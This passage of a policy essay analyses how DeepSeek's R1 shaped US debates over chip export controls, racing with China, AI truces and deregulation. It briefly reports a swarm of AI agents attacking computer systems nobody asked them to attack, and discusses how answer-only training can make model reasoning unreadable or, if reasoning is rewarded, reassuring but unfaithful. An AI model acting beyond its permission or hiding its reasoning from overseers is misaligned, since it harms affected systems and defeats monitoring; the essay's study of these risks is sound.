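Liang also said that Chinese companies needed up to four times the computing power to match the best foreign results. CSIS attributes this to their using H800s instead of H100s, but in the passage that Heim and Huang quote, Liang describes one factor of two in computing power and another in data efficiency, which is how much a model learns from a given amount of text. Data efficiency depends more on training methods than on chips, so at least half of the fourfold gap may have had nothing to do with the controls.

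The dispute depends on how good Chinese AI would be if the controls had never existed, which nobody can observe. CSIS thinks China might already be ahead in that case, since it was close to the United States in research and data centre spending before 2022. It also notes that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so most of the chips it sold to China would otherwise have gone to American buyers. That weakens Brookings' complaint that the controls cost American companies sales, at least while the shortage lasted.

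Brundage and CSIS make the stronger argument about DeepSeek itself, because it is hard to believe that the company would have built worse models with more chips. They respond less convincingly to Brookings' longer-term warning that China will end up with efficient methods and its own chips.

### Nvidia's argument about Huawei

Nvidia responded to R1 by saying that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". More broadly, it argues that the controls help Chinese chipmakers, because customers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve. Brundage worried that Nvidia would use the DeepSeek story to get the rules relaxed.

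When ChinaTalk put Nvidia's argument to Amodei in February 2025, he said it was "probably correct" over 10 to 15 years. But he thought the contest would be settled in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, which made what happened in 15 years almost irrelevant. Their disagreement is mainly about timing. A policy that slows China now and strengthens Huawei later makes sense to someone who expects the decisive systems within a few years, but if AI improves gradually over decades, it may just give Nvidia's biggest future competitor a protected market.

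CSIS took Huawei more seriously than Amodei did. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi that he was less worried than before about the supply of advanced chips. Ren said he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS concluded that the controls could slow Huawei but not stop it, and that they would succeed only if the United States also prevented large-scale smuggling.

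### How the forecasts have held up

It is too early to judge Amodei's main forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he was still saying powerful AI could arrive within one or two years, which means by about the end of 2027.

He also expected the gap in chips to grow a lot, and by the best available figures it did. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. So far there is little sign that the controls have created a serious rival to Nvidia. Anthropic chose these figures to support a policy it favours, and they leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle, rent abroad or buy legally. In January 2026 the Trump administration was easing its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Amodei compared the move to "selling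 nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

If chips decide who leads, a growing gap in chips should eventually produce a growing gap in models. The gap in models had not grown by the middle of 2026. In January 2025 Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, put V4 Pro about 8 months behind the best American models. The two estimates come from different methods, but they suggest that DeepSeek did not fall further behind for more than a year. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14.

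Some measures showed the gap shrinking. Import AI (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found the leading open-weight models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu, to be 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models when British and American government testers had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, so that headline went too far. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

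Amodei was wrong about how soon the crossover point would pass. He expected it to "rapidly" become harder for several companies to make good reasoning models, but eighteen months later Moonshot and Zhipu had joined DeepSeek close behind the leading American companies. He was right that DeepSeek would not simply overtake them, as every model at the top of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

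In 2026, Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had stayed close because of their talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation of American models. This is plausible, but a critic could argue from the same facts that clever engineering makes up for missing chips better than Amodei acknowledged. The easing of the rules makes it harder to tell who is right, because Chinese companies never faced the controls Amodei had asked for.

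If Anthropic is right, the Chinese lag should grow once distillation and the loopholes become harder to exploit. An early hint came at the end of November 2026, when *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might slip as much as nine months behind, and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. But nine months is within the range Epoch AI had already measured. A week later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had taken only 93 days to match one American model, although it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best model on another index.

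Amodei's claims for the controls have become more modest. In June 2026 he said that chip controls, transparency laws and data on AI's effect on jobs "are not enough", although safety advocates had pushed for these measures because little else seemed possible. Anthropic still hoped that tighter controls and a stop to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. CAISI measured a US lead of about eight months, and the six-month safety pause that Amodei had once suggested would reduce it to about two.

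## Why did other safety advocates read R1 as a warning against racing?

Other safety advocates thought the race with China was itself the danger, and that R1 had made it worse. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Prize for his work on AI, said in Paris on 6 February 2025 that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. He was presenting the first International AI Safety Report, to which about 100 experts had contributed under his supervision. He called for heavier international regulation.

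The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit headed by Max Tegmark, thought R1 cast doubt on the point of racing. If a Chinese company could nearly catch up despite the chip controls, a lasting American lead might be out of reach. In its newsletter *The AI 'Shadow of Evil'* (2025), the institute asked both countries to work on reducing the risks, together if possible.

Tegmark's own objection goes further and predates R1. In November 2024, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024), he called the race to human-level AI a "suicide race" because whoever got there first would lose control of the machines. If he is right, an American lead would not protect the United States. But he expected the US and Chinese governments to step in with safety standards. In 2025, as Chinese models caught up, he told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the "arms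 race mentality is deeply dangerous".

### How a smaller lead could make AI less safe

A smaller lead leaves a company less time to test a model and fix any problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He added that rules work only if most nations agree to them.

In the weeks after R1's release, Google DeepMind updated its safety framework, which sets out its precautions for dangerous models, and wrote that its adoption of them "may depend on whether" other developers adopted similar ones. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* described this as practically a request for regulation. The clause is good evidence that a company's caution depends on its rivals, though it applies to American rivals as much as to Chinese ones.

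OpenAI, meanwhile, released a research tool called Deep Research, at first only to subscribers paying $200 a month, without the usual report on its safety tests. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, thought this broke one of OpenAI's voluntary commitments. OpenAI told Transformer that it had tested the model and would publish the full report once the tool was generally available. So OpenAI seems to have delayed the report rather than the tests, and nothing connects the delay to DeepSeek in particular.

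Open weights also make rules harder to enforce, because no single government can control a model once people everywhere have copies. Google had just reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries were using its Gemini model. Publicly available jailbreaks had failed to get past Gemini's safeguards, and Google had closed accounts linked to misuse. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that nobody can police a model like R1 this way, because hackers can run it privately. The Center still supported chip controls, but concluded that any safety strategy would have to account for China having very capable models.

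Amodei was less worried about openness as such. He told ChinaTalk that a model's power is what matters for security. He didn't want China to get a very powerful model, whether by theft or by release, but thought neither mattered much for a less powerful one. That view makes it very important when open models become dangerous, and by mid-2026 the best of them trailed closed models on cyber tasks by well under a year.

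### Training that rewards only the answer

R1 also raised the technical worry that training could make a model's reasoning unreadable. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes out and look for signs of cheating or deception, which is one of the few easy ways to check what it is doing. But as Transformer noted, DeepSeek's training rewarded correct answers regardless of whether people could follow the reasoning. If an unreadable shorthand leads to more correct answers, reinforcement learning will favour it. The mixture of English and Chinese in DeepSeek's first version was a mild case of this.

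The criticism fits that first version better than the R1 that people downloaded, because DeepSeek trained the final model on readable examples. DeepSeek's paper also describes an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which made the model slightly worse at its tasks. This is a concrete example of what Bengio feared, since a company in a close race has a reason to give up readable reasoning for better performance.

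Rewarding only the answer also has an advantage. If training rewarded reasoning that looked good to a human reader, the model could learn to produce reassuring text that had little to do with how it reached its answer. It may be safer to keep the reasoning in ordinary language and not otherwise reward or penalize it.

Protecting the American lead can also reduce openness. Amodei told ChinaTalk that some companies hide their models' reasoning from users to make distillation harder. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full, so outside researchers could study it more easily than o1's.

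### The argument for a truce

The most developed case against racing came in March 2025, when Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, published *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They doubted that China had caught up, since o3 was still well ahead of R1, but argued that if it had, the United States should race less.

They compare the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. It might make sense to run if you start half a mile from the finish while your opponent is at the beginning, but two runners who start level would do much better to call the race off.

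Some made-up numbers make the logic clearer. Suppose a country values dominating the world at +1, being dominated at −3, and the present balance of power at 0. If *p* is its chance of winning, racing is worth

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. At even odds racing is worth −1 to each country, so both would gain from a truce. At 80% the United States would prefer to race and China would be desperate to stop. A truce is therefore easiest to agree when neither side is confident, which is roughly the situation that Amodei wants export controls to prevent.

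Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has no finish line, and that each increase in a country's lead may be worth more than the last. They reply that in such a race the first steps away from a tie bring the least benefit, and the rival can match them. This reply is less convincing, because if large leads are very valuable, the first step is valuable as a way of getting one. A country that thinks ahead therefore has good reason to fight for it.

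Their alternative is a joint American and Chinese laboratory, with equal control and profits, that stays at the frontier so that both countries get the strongest systems at the same time. Each side would still worry that the other was racing in secret. The advocates answer that the best models need huge, conspicuous facilities, and that the New START treaty let the United States and Russia check each other's nuclear arsenals until relations collapsed over Ukraine. R1 weakens the argument about facilities, because when training gets cheaper every year, a small hidden cluster can eventually train a model that once needed a huge one, even if it can't train the best model of its day.

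Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, called R1 a "dangerous inflection point" in *A Cold War Model for AI* (2025), but put their hopes in deterrence modeled on mutual assured destruction. They pointed out that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years.

### The Carnegie proposal

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer study Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In the article that Transformer quotes, they wrote that the United States must do everything it can to stay ahead of China, but must also prepare for a world in which both countries have extraordinarily powerful and possibly dangerous AI. To prepare, they proposed "limited, carefully scoped, and security-conscious exchanges" with China on how to keep humans in control of advanced systems.

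They chose the subject well, because neither government wants to lose control of its own AI, and a method for keeping control helps a rival less than a better training method would. Even Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety techniques. Such techniques can still help a rival, though, since a model that reliably does what it is told is also a more useful weapon.

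Singer thought that Chinese companies were already moving this way. In December 2024, a month before R1, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese firms signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared them with the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed those. Parts of the two texts are identical. Both sets of companies promised to:

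- attack their own models in search of severe threats (red-teaming)
- be open about what their models can and can't do
- set up teams responsible for security

The Chinese text has more on data security than the Seoul text and includes a line on safeguards for open-source models, which matters for DeepSeek. But it has no equivalent of the red lines at the center of the Seoul text, which are levels of danger that a company names in advance along with what it will do if a model reaches them. Singer suggested that Beijing didn't want to appear to overregulate AI while relying on it for growth.

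The commitments were voluntary, but a think tank under China's industry ministry announced them and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. An earlier pledge from the same alliance had become the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so Singer thought these commitments might also become law.

Little is publicly known about what the companies did to keep their promises, and without red lines it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a promise has been broken. The early signs were poor. Shortly after R1 came out, Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out hard-to-find information on biological weapons. Singer had hoped that more Chinese firms would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the summit "revealed deep fractures" between governments, according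 to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The Trump administration had stopped US AI Safety Institute staff from attending.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei agrees with Bengio that a close race is dangerous but disagrees about the remedy. If the United States and China were neck and neck, he told ChinaTalk, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing on, because AI has so much economic and military value. No law can bind the two countries as it can bind American companies, because they exist in what he called "Hobbesian international anarchy". He believed American officials had already tried to discuss AI safety with China and had found little interest. He preferred to gain a lead through chip controls because that doesn't depend on China keeping its word.

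He still favoured seeking agreements, which he said might make things "10% safer", and he thought the United States should take that 10%. He expected America to lead by two years at most, so it would eventually have to negotiate some kind of international governance, and he wanted it to do so from a position of strength. He thought proof that AI threatened every country would change the situation, and he told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to produce it.

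By September 2026, Amodei thought there was enough evidence to justify slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he cites AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then getting companies in democracies to limit their pace together, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He maintains that a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for one, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling them.

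Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, without giving up the American lead. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead makes that difficult. If American companies reached a critical level 12 months late and Chinese companies kept to their old schedule, China would get there four months before them. With a 24-month delay, it would get there 16 months before them. The Chinese companies might slow down too, since they learn partly from American models, and tighter controls might delay them further. But unless one of these effects is large, Amodei's plan needs China's cooperation far more than his position in 2025 did.

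### Where the two views meet and where they clash

China first dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fear-mongering", as Wilkins reported in mid-September in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

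When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That extends an understanding between Biden and Xi about nuclear weapons. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi pressed for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, although Amodei had expected Beijing to be the reluctant side.

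These talks are close to what Sheehan and Singer proposed, and they show that chip controls and dialogue can coexist. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But neither country has agreed to slow down. An agreement to talk requires almost nothing of either country, so it is weak evidence that the two could keep a more demanding one.

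The United States could also use controls to bargain with China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to restrict trade until China agrees to a pace of AI development that binds both countries. This is tougher than the joint laboratory Salib proposed with Goldstein in 2025, and it brings him closer to Amodei's position. The threat can work only if the United States is willing to lift the pressure once China agrees.

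Safety advocates disagree about whether the United States should try to stay ahead of China. In May 2026 Anthropic was still arguing that democracies "must lead" in AI. But China gains nothing by signing a deal if the export controls are meant to secure a lasting lead, so a deal would require the United States to let China come closer at some point. Nor can the United States share the strongest systems with China through a joint laboratory while denying it the chips. People who think the greatest danger is losing control of AI can accept a Chinese model as good as America's if both are safe, but Amodei can't, because he also fears what the Chinese government would do with it.

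## Why did accelerationists and the White House read R1 as a case for deregulation?

While safety advocates argued about whether to outrun China or negotiate with it, the Trump administration and its allies in the technology industry decided that American AI companies needed fewer rules. Most of them had said so within about three weeks of R1's release. Their statements differ considerably, and one of the best known doesn't mention regulation.

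### From Sputnik to Paris

The phrase that stuck came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had campaigned against California's safety bill. His entire post on Sunday 26 January 2025 read "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. Washington responded to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a huge federal spending programme, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour deregulation.

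The next day, David Sacks wrote on X that R1 showed Trump was "right to rescind the Biden EO", meaning Executive Order 14110. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added "Obviously not". Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes the post.

A day later Sacks gave a different explanation on television. According to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he put the American lead at three to six months and said that American companies had become "a little bit complacent", hadn't realized how close the Chinese were, and had wasted time on diversity initiatives. These are complaints about the companies' own choices, and if complacency let DeepSeek catch up, Biden's order was not the main problem.

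Trump discussed both AI regulation and DeepSeek at the dinner for House Republicans where he called R1 a wake-up call. The official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), shows that he began with Biden's AI rules, which he said he had revoked so that companies could focus on being the best instead of "the most woken". He then welcomed DeepSeek's cheaper method, "if it's true", but did not say that it proved anything about the rules. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said "No" and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. Trump's pleasure is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that R1 exposed serious damage to American companies.

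Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's firm, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). He wrote that R1 "confirmed how counterproductive" Biden's AI strategy had been. He said Biden's executive order had tried to limit computing power, ban open models and let the biggest companies shape the rules in their own favour. Biden's officials had worried that China would copy open American models, but American companies were now rushing to copy an open Chinese one. Rampell expected cheap AI to spread into all kinds of software, much as James Watt's efficient steam engine increased the demand for coal. He wanted light regulation so that American start-ups would benefit most.

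At the Paris summit on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* records. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He criticised European regulation, above all the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to act against illegal and harmful content. He mentioned neither China nor DeepSeek, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*.

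Vance came closest to mentioning DeepSeek when he warned about "cheap tech" that authoritarian governments subsidize and export, such as CCTV and 5G equipment. In the longer passage on Grabien, an archive of news clips, he says that partnering with such governments means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Many listeners must have thought of DeepSeek. But Vance was giving other countries a reason to avoid Chinese products, which is close to the trust claim, and he didn't use the warning to argue for deregulation. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, which is the security claim. The speech shows where the administration stood on regulation, but it is poor evidence that R1 influenced that position.

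### The argument in four steps

Sacks and Rampell between them supply an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Biden's order slowed American AI companies down.
2. China placed no comparable burden on its own companies.
3. This difference helped DeepSeek catch up, so R1 is evidence of the damage.
4. With the order gone, American companies will pull further ahead.

The first two steps are claims about the law in each country, which makes them fairly easy to check.

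### What Biden's order asked of companies

Biden's order applied mainly to the government, not the private sector, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The order required federal agencies to study AI's effects on cybersecurity, education, work and public benefits, and to make it easier for foreign AI specialists to come to the United States.

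Section 4.2 was the part of the order that bound developers (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or planning to, had to tell the government about the training and how it was protected, who held the weights and how they were secured, and how the model did in safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological data had a lower threshold. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The reporting duty gave the government no power to stop a release.

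DeepSeek's own models show how high the main threshold was. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training V3 took about one thirtieth of the computing power at which Biden's order required a report, and turning V3 into R1 added only about 5% to the chip-hours. An American company could have built both models without filing a report on either.

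The order did cover the larger models that American companies were planning, and those companies had to spend some time on the paperwork. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed permanent rules requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished them when Trump took office. OpenAI showed o1 that same September, less than a year after Biden signed the order, and announced o3 in December. Neither Sacks nor Rampell names a model that the order delayed.

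Rampell also gets parts of the order wrong. The 10^26 figure triggered a report and didn't cap computing power. The order didn't ban open models either. It told the Commerce Department to study them and, in the Internet Governance Project's summary, to judge how much risk they added to what already existed. Even Adam Thierer, a critic of Biden's AI policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the administration "generally supported open-source AI". Trump had also left in place one of Biden's AI orders, on building data centres and clean power, according to Fox News, though Rampell believed he had thrown them all out.

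Fox Business reports that a separate Biden directive told federal agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show that the tools weren't harming the public. This could have indirectly hurt American AI companies by slowing government purchases. But Trump told the White House to revise that directive rather than drop it, and slower purchases would hardly explain how a Chinese laboratory matched o1.

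### China's rules on generative AI

Sacks's "Obviously not" is true only in the narrow sense that China did not require developers of the largest models to share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. China did have binding rules on generative AI, as Meyer noted at the time, and in one respect they were stricter than anything in Biden's order.

China began with rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, and on deepfakes, from January 2023. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* followed in August 2023. They cover companies that offer the public in mainland China services that generate text, images, audio or video. These companies must keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values" and free of content such as calls to overthrow the state. They must also get their training data from lawful sources and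 respect intellectual property and personal information. If a service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any popular chatbot, the company must also undergo a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities.

A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company tests the model on a sample of questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

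China's approval requirement can delay a launch. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the whole Chinese public until the end of August, once it had approval. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT on its first day to anyone who signed up. No federal rule, under Biden or since, had made an American company wait for such permission.

The Chinese rules barely address the dangers that most worry safety advocates, such as help with biological weapons, and they exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. They therefore constrained DeepSeek's chatbot far more than the training of R1. They also made R1 a worse product, since it avoids or distorts topics that the Communist Party considers sensitive. Thierer describes the censorship as "embedded by design".

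Accelerationists also contradict each other about Chinese regulation. Some say that China has no rules, but Rampell writes that the number of start-ups founded there each year fell from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024, and he blames "Chinese regulatory overreach". If he is right, the country with the more damaging regulation caught up, so R1 isn't evidence that regulation decides who leads, though DeepSeek might have done even better under lighter rules.

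### Did the difference in rules produce R1?

Biden's order was light and China had rules of its own, so a difference in regulation does little to explain R1. Other explanations fit the facts better. DeepSeek had a large stock of Nvidia chips and a skilled team, and the method behind o1 turned out to be cheap to reproduce. Ball, who wanted less regulation, explained R1 without mentioning Biden's order. He thought the breakthrough behind o1 was fairly simple and that nobody can monopolize a discovery. He wrote that government can reduce China's computing power, but "it cannot weaken the minds of China's finest researchers."

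Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, and he did so on the day of R1's release, so R1 was not the reason. He signed a second order, setting out his own approach to AI, on 23 January, three days before Andreessen's post and four days before the stock market fell. These dates don't contradict Sacks, who said only that R1 had proved Trump right. But R1 could prove that only if the revoked order had been doing harm, and Sacks offered no evidence that it had.

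The prediction in the fourth step has had almost two years to come true. Neither Epoch AI's estimates of the Chinese lag nor CAISI's give any sign that the American lead grew much after Trump revoked the order. That is what one would expect if the order had cost companies very little. (Trump's own AI order of June 2026 includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.)

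### Ball's version: keep the chip controls, stop the state laws

Sacks and Rampell could better defend their view by arguing that the danger lay in future rules. The White House partly made this argument when it complained, in a passage quoted by Fox Business, that the requirements of Biden's order "would stifle private sector innovation". Ball made the case in detail on 28 January 2025, while rejecting the idea that R1 had discredited chip controls.

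Ball thought the controls were meant to deny China the computing power to serve AI to millions or billions of people, because the economic and military gains come from using a model widely. He thought they were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching one benchmark score. Andreessen's side was divided over the controls, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told Americans to "race faster" but also to tighten them, according to Fox Business.

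Ball did think R1 exposed a shortage of American open-weight models. Washington had mocked Meta for releasing open-weight models as often as it had praised the company. The ENFORCE Act, which Ball says would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of the most advanced open-weight models, had nearly become part of the annual defence bill. He argued that open models could give the United States influence abroad, and that if American companies didn't supply them, Chinese ones would.

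R1 supports Ball's argument much better than it supports anything Sacks said. Developers around the world were downloading a Chinese model partly because its weights were free, and a law against releasing American weights would not have stopped them. But Ball thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks only until models became capable of things like large autonomous cyberattacks, which o1 and R1 were not. By mid-2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so his argument is weaker now than when he made it.

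Ball was most worried about the states. Analysts expected as many as a thousand AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. He considered many of them harmless, but others would burden developers and the businesses that use AI. At least a dozen states were debating bills against algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of people by automated systems. Colorado had already passed one, due to take effect in 2026, and its governor had complained of its "complex compliance regime" while signing it. The Texas bill would have created a regulator with power to make binding rules for "ethical and responsible" AI. Ball expected California and New York to respond by creating regulators too, and thought that without federal action the states would settle the basis of American AI policy within a year.

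These bills would mostly have affected companies using AI in decisions about people, such as hiring, so they would have done little to slow the training of a rival to R1. But they matter on Ball's view of the race. If a country gains by using AI widely, laws that make employers and banks nervous about using it hold it back, even if they never delay a model. Ball's position is more coherent than Sacks's, but it depends less on DeepSeek, since Ball could have written the same warning about state laws had R1 never appeared.

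### The hearing of April 2025

On the morning of 8 April 2025, a subcommittee of the House Science Committee heard the cases for deregulation and for controls at a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". The witnesses, who included Thierer and Gregory Allen, disagreed about what to do, but Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) reports that they warned against dismissing China's progress as mere imitation.

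Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, admitted to being stunned, having told another committee ten months earlier that the United States was lucky to be firmly ahead. Less than two months after R1, Alibaba and Tencent had already released models that they said matched or beat it. Thierer concluded that "traditional containment strategies won't work" and that America had to stay ahead by moving faster. He wanted Congress to pass a national framework that either overrode the almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals or put a moratorium on them. House Republicans wrote such a moratorium into a bill the following month. Thierer wanted to follow the example of the 1990s, when a Republican Congress and the Clinton administration agreed on light rules for the internet.

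Thierer also criticised his own side in an essay attached to his testimony. He complained that Trump's new AI order did nothing about state laws. He told conservatives to stop attacking big technology companies and to let in more skilled immigrants, because talented Chinese students who can't come to America will build AI at home. On immigration he was close to Biden's order, which had tried to attract the same people.

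Thierer distrusted treaties as well as containment. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built them on a massive scale, and he expected China to treat an AI safety agreement the same way. The precedent is a good reason not to rely on promises, but it is a weaker objection to the truce that Goldstein and Salib proposed, which would depend on a system of inspections that the convention lacked.

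Allen, who wrote the CSIS study of DeepSeek, told the same lawmakers that containment had barely been tried. In *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, he granted that the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China had some merit, but rejected the claim that DeepSeek had made large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary. He described other leaks besides the H800 loophole. Smugglers had since learned to copy the serial numbers of servers already sent to China onto other machines, so that inspectors would find the expected numbers. Two Chinese companies had legally bought American tools for making older kinds of chip, then sold them to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which needed them for advanced ones. Allen blamed Congress for giving the bureau that enforces the controls "grossly inadequate resources", and asked for more money, skilled staff and enforcement agents.

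He also thought the press coverage of R1 was "out of proportion to its technical achievements", since the model had only caught up with the best American models of the previous summer. Part of the excitement came from users of free chatbots seeing a model's reasoning written out for the first time. He was more worried that China would learn to mass-produce AI chips.

Thierer's and Allen's recommendations are compatible. Thierer accepted that controls on hardware would "still play a role, at least in the short term", and Allen's testimony didn't discuss state laws. They disagree about whether slowing China is a realistic aim. Thierer argues that it isn't and quotes Ball's line about the minds of China's researchers, although Ball wrote it in an article defending the controls. Allen has the stronger argument, because the results of leaky controls don't show what well-enforced ones would do.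 But he has no proof that more money would stop the leaks.

### How much R1 adds to the fear of future rules

R1 made delay a greater threat to the American lead, whatever the merits of the state bills. A law that held up every American release by three months would use up half or all of the lead that Sacks estimated. This is the soundest argument an accelerationist can draw from R1, and it holds even if Biden's order hurt no one.

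But the accelerationists mostly counted bills instead of showing that the laws in question cause delays of that size. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, told a different House committee that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months. Most bills never become law, and many that do have no effect on when a company releases a model. California's SB 1047 would have been a proper test because it directly addressed the most powerful models, but the governor had vetoed it four months before R1.

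The complaint about a patchwork of state laws also doesn't justify full deregulation. Fifty conflicting laws burden a company operating nationwide, but a single federal law would solve that problem whether it was strict or lenient. Witnesses at the April hearing regretted that the United States had no federal framework for AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s AI Rise Flagged as Risk as US Lacks a Federal Framework* (2025). A safety advocate could share that regret and ask for one national testing requirement. Thierer's moratorium would instead have stopped the states from regulating AI and left Congress to decide later whether to regulate it.

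## What did independent tests find about the safety of DeepSeek's models?

Companies and university researchers started testing R1 within days of its release, and most of them found it less safe than the best American models. Their results are relevant to the trust claim, but public debate mixed up three problems: harmful answers, weak security in DeepSeek's app, and political censorship. The problems hurt different people, and a customer that downloads the weights and runs R1 on its own machines avoids only some of them.

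| Flaw | Who bears the harm | Does running the weights yourself avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Mostly other people | No, and it removes DeepSeek's own filter |
| Insecure app or exposed data | The app's users | Yes |
| Censorship by the app's filter | The app's users | Yes |
| Censorship trained into the weights | Anyone who uses the model | No, unless somebody retrains it |
| Less secure code on sensitive subjects | The customer who uses the code | No |

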